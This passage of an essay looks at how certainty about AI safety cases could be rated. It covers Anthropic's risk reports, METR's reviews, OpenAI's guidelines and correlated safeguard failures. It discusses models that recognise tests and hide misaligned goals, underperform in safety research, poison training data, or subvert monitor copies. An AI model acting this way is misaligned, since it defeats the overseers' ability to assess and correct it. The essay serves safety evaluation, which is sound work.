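That is about 1 in 900, or eleven times the original figure, although the company has no evidence that the model is any more dangerous than it thought. The disadvantage is that readers who see only the new level can't tell whether the company found a new danger or lost confidence in its tests.

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in the same Risk Report. It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low" but, according to a news report carried by Webull, said it was less confident in that assessment than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured improvements in the models. Anthropic also raised its rating for a third risk, help with known chemical and biological weapons. The ai.rud.is commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the increase to an eleven-month gap in the company's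 classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

Doubt raised one risk level but left another unchanged, and both were labeled "low". If Anthropic reported its certainty about each risk separately, with reasons, readers could compare them.

### How METR and OpenAI express doubt

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this kind of separate reporting. It covers an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, meaning that it would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For each claim, METR judges whether the analysis supports it, whether Anthropic gave enough information, and whether METR agrees with it.

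| Anthropic's claim | Analysis | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
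| The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by quietly underperforming in safety research | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly |

METR uses "significant issue" for a problem that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. It therefore accepted Anthropic's risk level while telling readers that parts of the argument for it were weak. METR also agreed that the assessment found no dangerous goals, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears because METR was unsure whether the model could have hidden such goals.

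METR had two main objections. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the artificial tests, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. It also found very little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own.

METR says it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence is relatively direct, but it didn't exist when the developer was deciding whether to release the model. The same reviewer might reasonably have given a lower certainty rating before the release.

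OpenAI has expressed a more general doubt. It published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and as acknowledging that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI blamed the difficulty on the new and unpredictable complexity that comes with each increase in capability.

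This is a frank statement about safety cases in general, but it doesn't help readers judge any particular one. Someone deciding whether to continue training a model needs to know which claims about that model are weak. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't settle how much evidence OpenAI needs before it releases a model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also says the company holds back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

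### Could a middle rating become a licence to proceed?

Under GRADE, a certainty rating doesn't authorise anything, though a manager who wants to release a model might treat "moderate" as a pass and "low" as a pass with caveats. Moderate certainty could be plenty for the claim that a model rarely makes spelling mistakes, but far too little for the claim that it won't help someone start a pandemic.

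That answer probably won't restrain a company in a hurry. Medical panels know the rules and still make many strong recommendations on weak evidence without explaining why. The labels also influence what people do. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites research showing that health services adopt the World Health Organization's strong recommendations more often than its weak ones.

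A developer could reduce the danger by deciding before testing what rating it needs for each step of deployment. It might require moderate certainty that a model won't sabotage code to let its own staff use the model, and high certainty to let customers use it without a monitor. OpenAI's September guidelines contain a narrower rule of this type, advising developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set specific thresholds for blocking.

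The developer would have to commit to the exact claim as well as the rating. Otherwise, it could meet a requirement for "high certainty" by replacing a difficult claim about deployment with an easy one about the test. If it went ahead with a lower rating than it had promised, it should have to name the special circumstance that justified the exception, which the eight national guidelines failed to do.

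Replacing the ratings with pass or fail wouldn't solve the problem. The same manager would push for borderline evidence to pass, and readers would no longer see the reasons for doubt.

### When safeguards share a weakness

Developers often argue that a model is safe because several safeguards would all have to fail before it could do serious harm. OpenAI says its layers of protection "reduce dependence on any single safeguard". But a single finding can weaken the evidence for several safeguards at once, so reviewers who are moderately certain that each of three safeguards works can't necessarily be highly certain that at least one does.

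Suppose a developer relies on safety training, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and a second AI model that checks its code. Any one of these would be enough to prevent a disaster. GRADE attaches no percentages to its levels, so assume for this example that each safeguard has a 10% chance of being ineffective. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are ineffective is:

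0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

That is 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the developer tested all three safeguards on the same model, and there is a 5% chance that the model recognised the tests and behaved unusually well. If it did, none of the safeguards works. Each safeguard can also fail for reasons of its own, with probability *q*. To keep the total for each one at 10%:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10

q ≈ 0.053

The chance that *n* safeguards are all ineffective is then 0.05 + 0.95qⁿ.

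| Number of safeguards | All ineffective, if failures are independent | All ineffective, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Each safeguard is equally reliable in both columns. But with the shared weakness, the third safeguard adds almost no protection, and the developer is 50 times as likely to end up with none.

Suppose the developer then finds signs that the model did recognise the tests, which raises the chance of the shared failure from 5% to 20%. Each safeguard now has about a 24% chance of being ineffective. The chance that all three are ineffective is about 20%, but a reviewer who lowered each rating separately and then multiplied as before would put it at 1.4%.

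METR found a dependence like this in Anthropic's sabotage report, which describes eight ways a model could help cause a catastrophe. METR thought the arguments about three of them were weaker because they relied on the same alignment assessment. The three ways were underperforming in safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging government decisions. METR also pointed out that a prompt that makes one copy of a model misbehave might do the same to a copy acting as a monitor.

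A flaw in one experiment can also be a reason to doubt others. Anthropic told METR privately that its tests of how well Opus 4.6 could complete a secret side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in the report's other experiments.

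Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also combines several lines of evidence. It claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims worded less strongly, two as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence from several sources can add up to a strong case if the sources could not easily all be wrong for the same reason. But one of the four claims rests on experience with earlier Claude models and another on the current alignment assessment. If Anthropic judged the earlier models with similar tests, the same blind spot could affect both claims. Among its limitations, the report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

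Reviewers can write down the assumptions behind each rating to see which ones several ratings share. If several ratings depend on the model not having recognised its tests, reviewers should rate that assumption separately and count the safeguards that rely on it as roughly one safeguard. Developers can also choose safeguards that are likely to fail for different reasons. METR recommends using several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people checking their judgements. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet also complements safety training well, because it doesn't depend on the model behaving in real use as it did in tests.

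Some arguments fail if any one of their claims is wrong. If a safety case depends on three independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 73%. GRADE's practice of using the lowest rating could then be too generous, because the whole argument is less certain than its weakest claim.

### When developers rate their own evidence

An AI developer usually designs the tests, runs them, interprets the results and profits from releasing the model. If it also rates the certainty of the evidence, it has a reason to give a higher rating than the evidence supports.

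Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 shows how hard it is to judge this from outside. To argue that the model's abilities were limited, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, however, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them and recommended more rigorous tests.

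Outside review can correct some of these problems. METR received the unredacted report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report. Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of the first review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR attached each objection to a particular claim, so readers can see which objections remained.

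But Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which created a risk of publication bias. The risk was smaller because METR was free to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, people would have had reason to ask why, as they do when researchers register a trial and never publish the results.

Anthropic had the same power over METR's next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they had access only to the company's internal version of the report, and call their review "relatively lightweight". They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

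At OpenAI, staff may refer decisions about safeguards to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee those decisions. These bodies may catch mistakes, but they belong to the organisation whose evidence they are judging.

GRADE can't remove this conflict of interest, but because raters give written reasons, outsiders can more easily challenge a generous rating. Regulators and customers could ask several independent groups to rate the same evidence and then average the ratings, which made them more reliable in medicine. If only the developer has rated the evidence, they would be wise to treat its rating as the highest the evidence might deserve.
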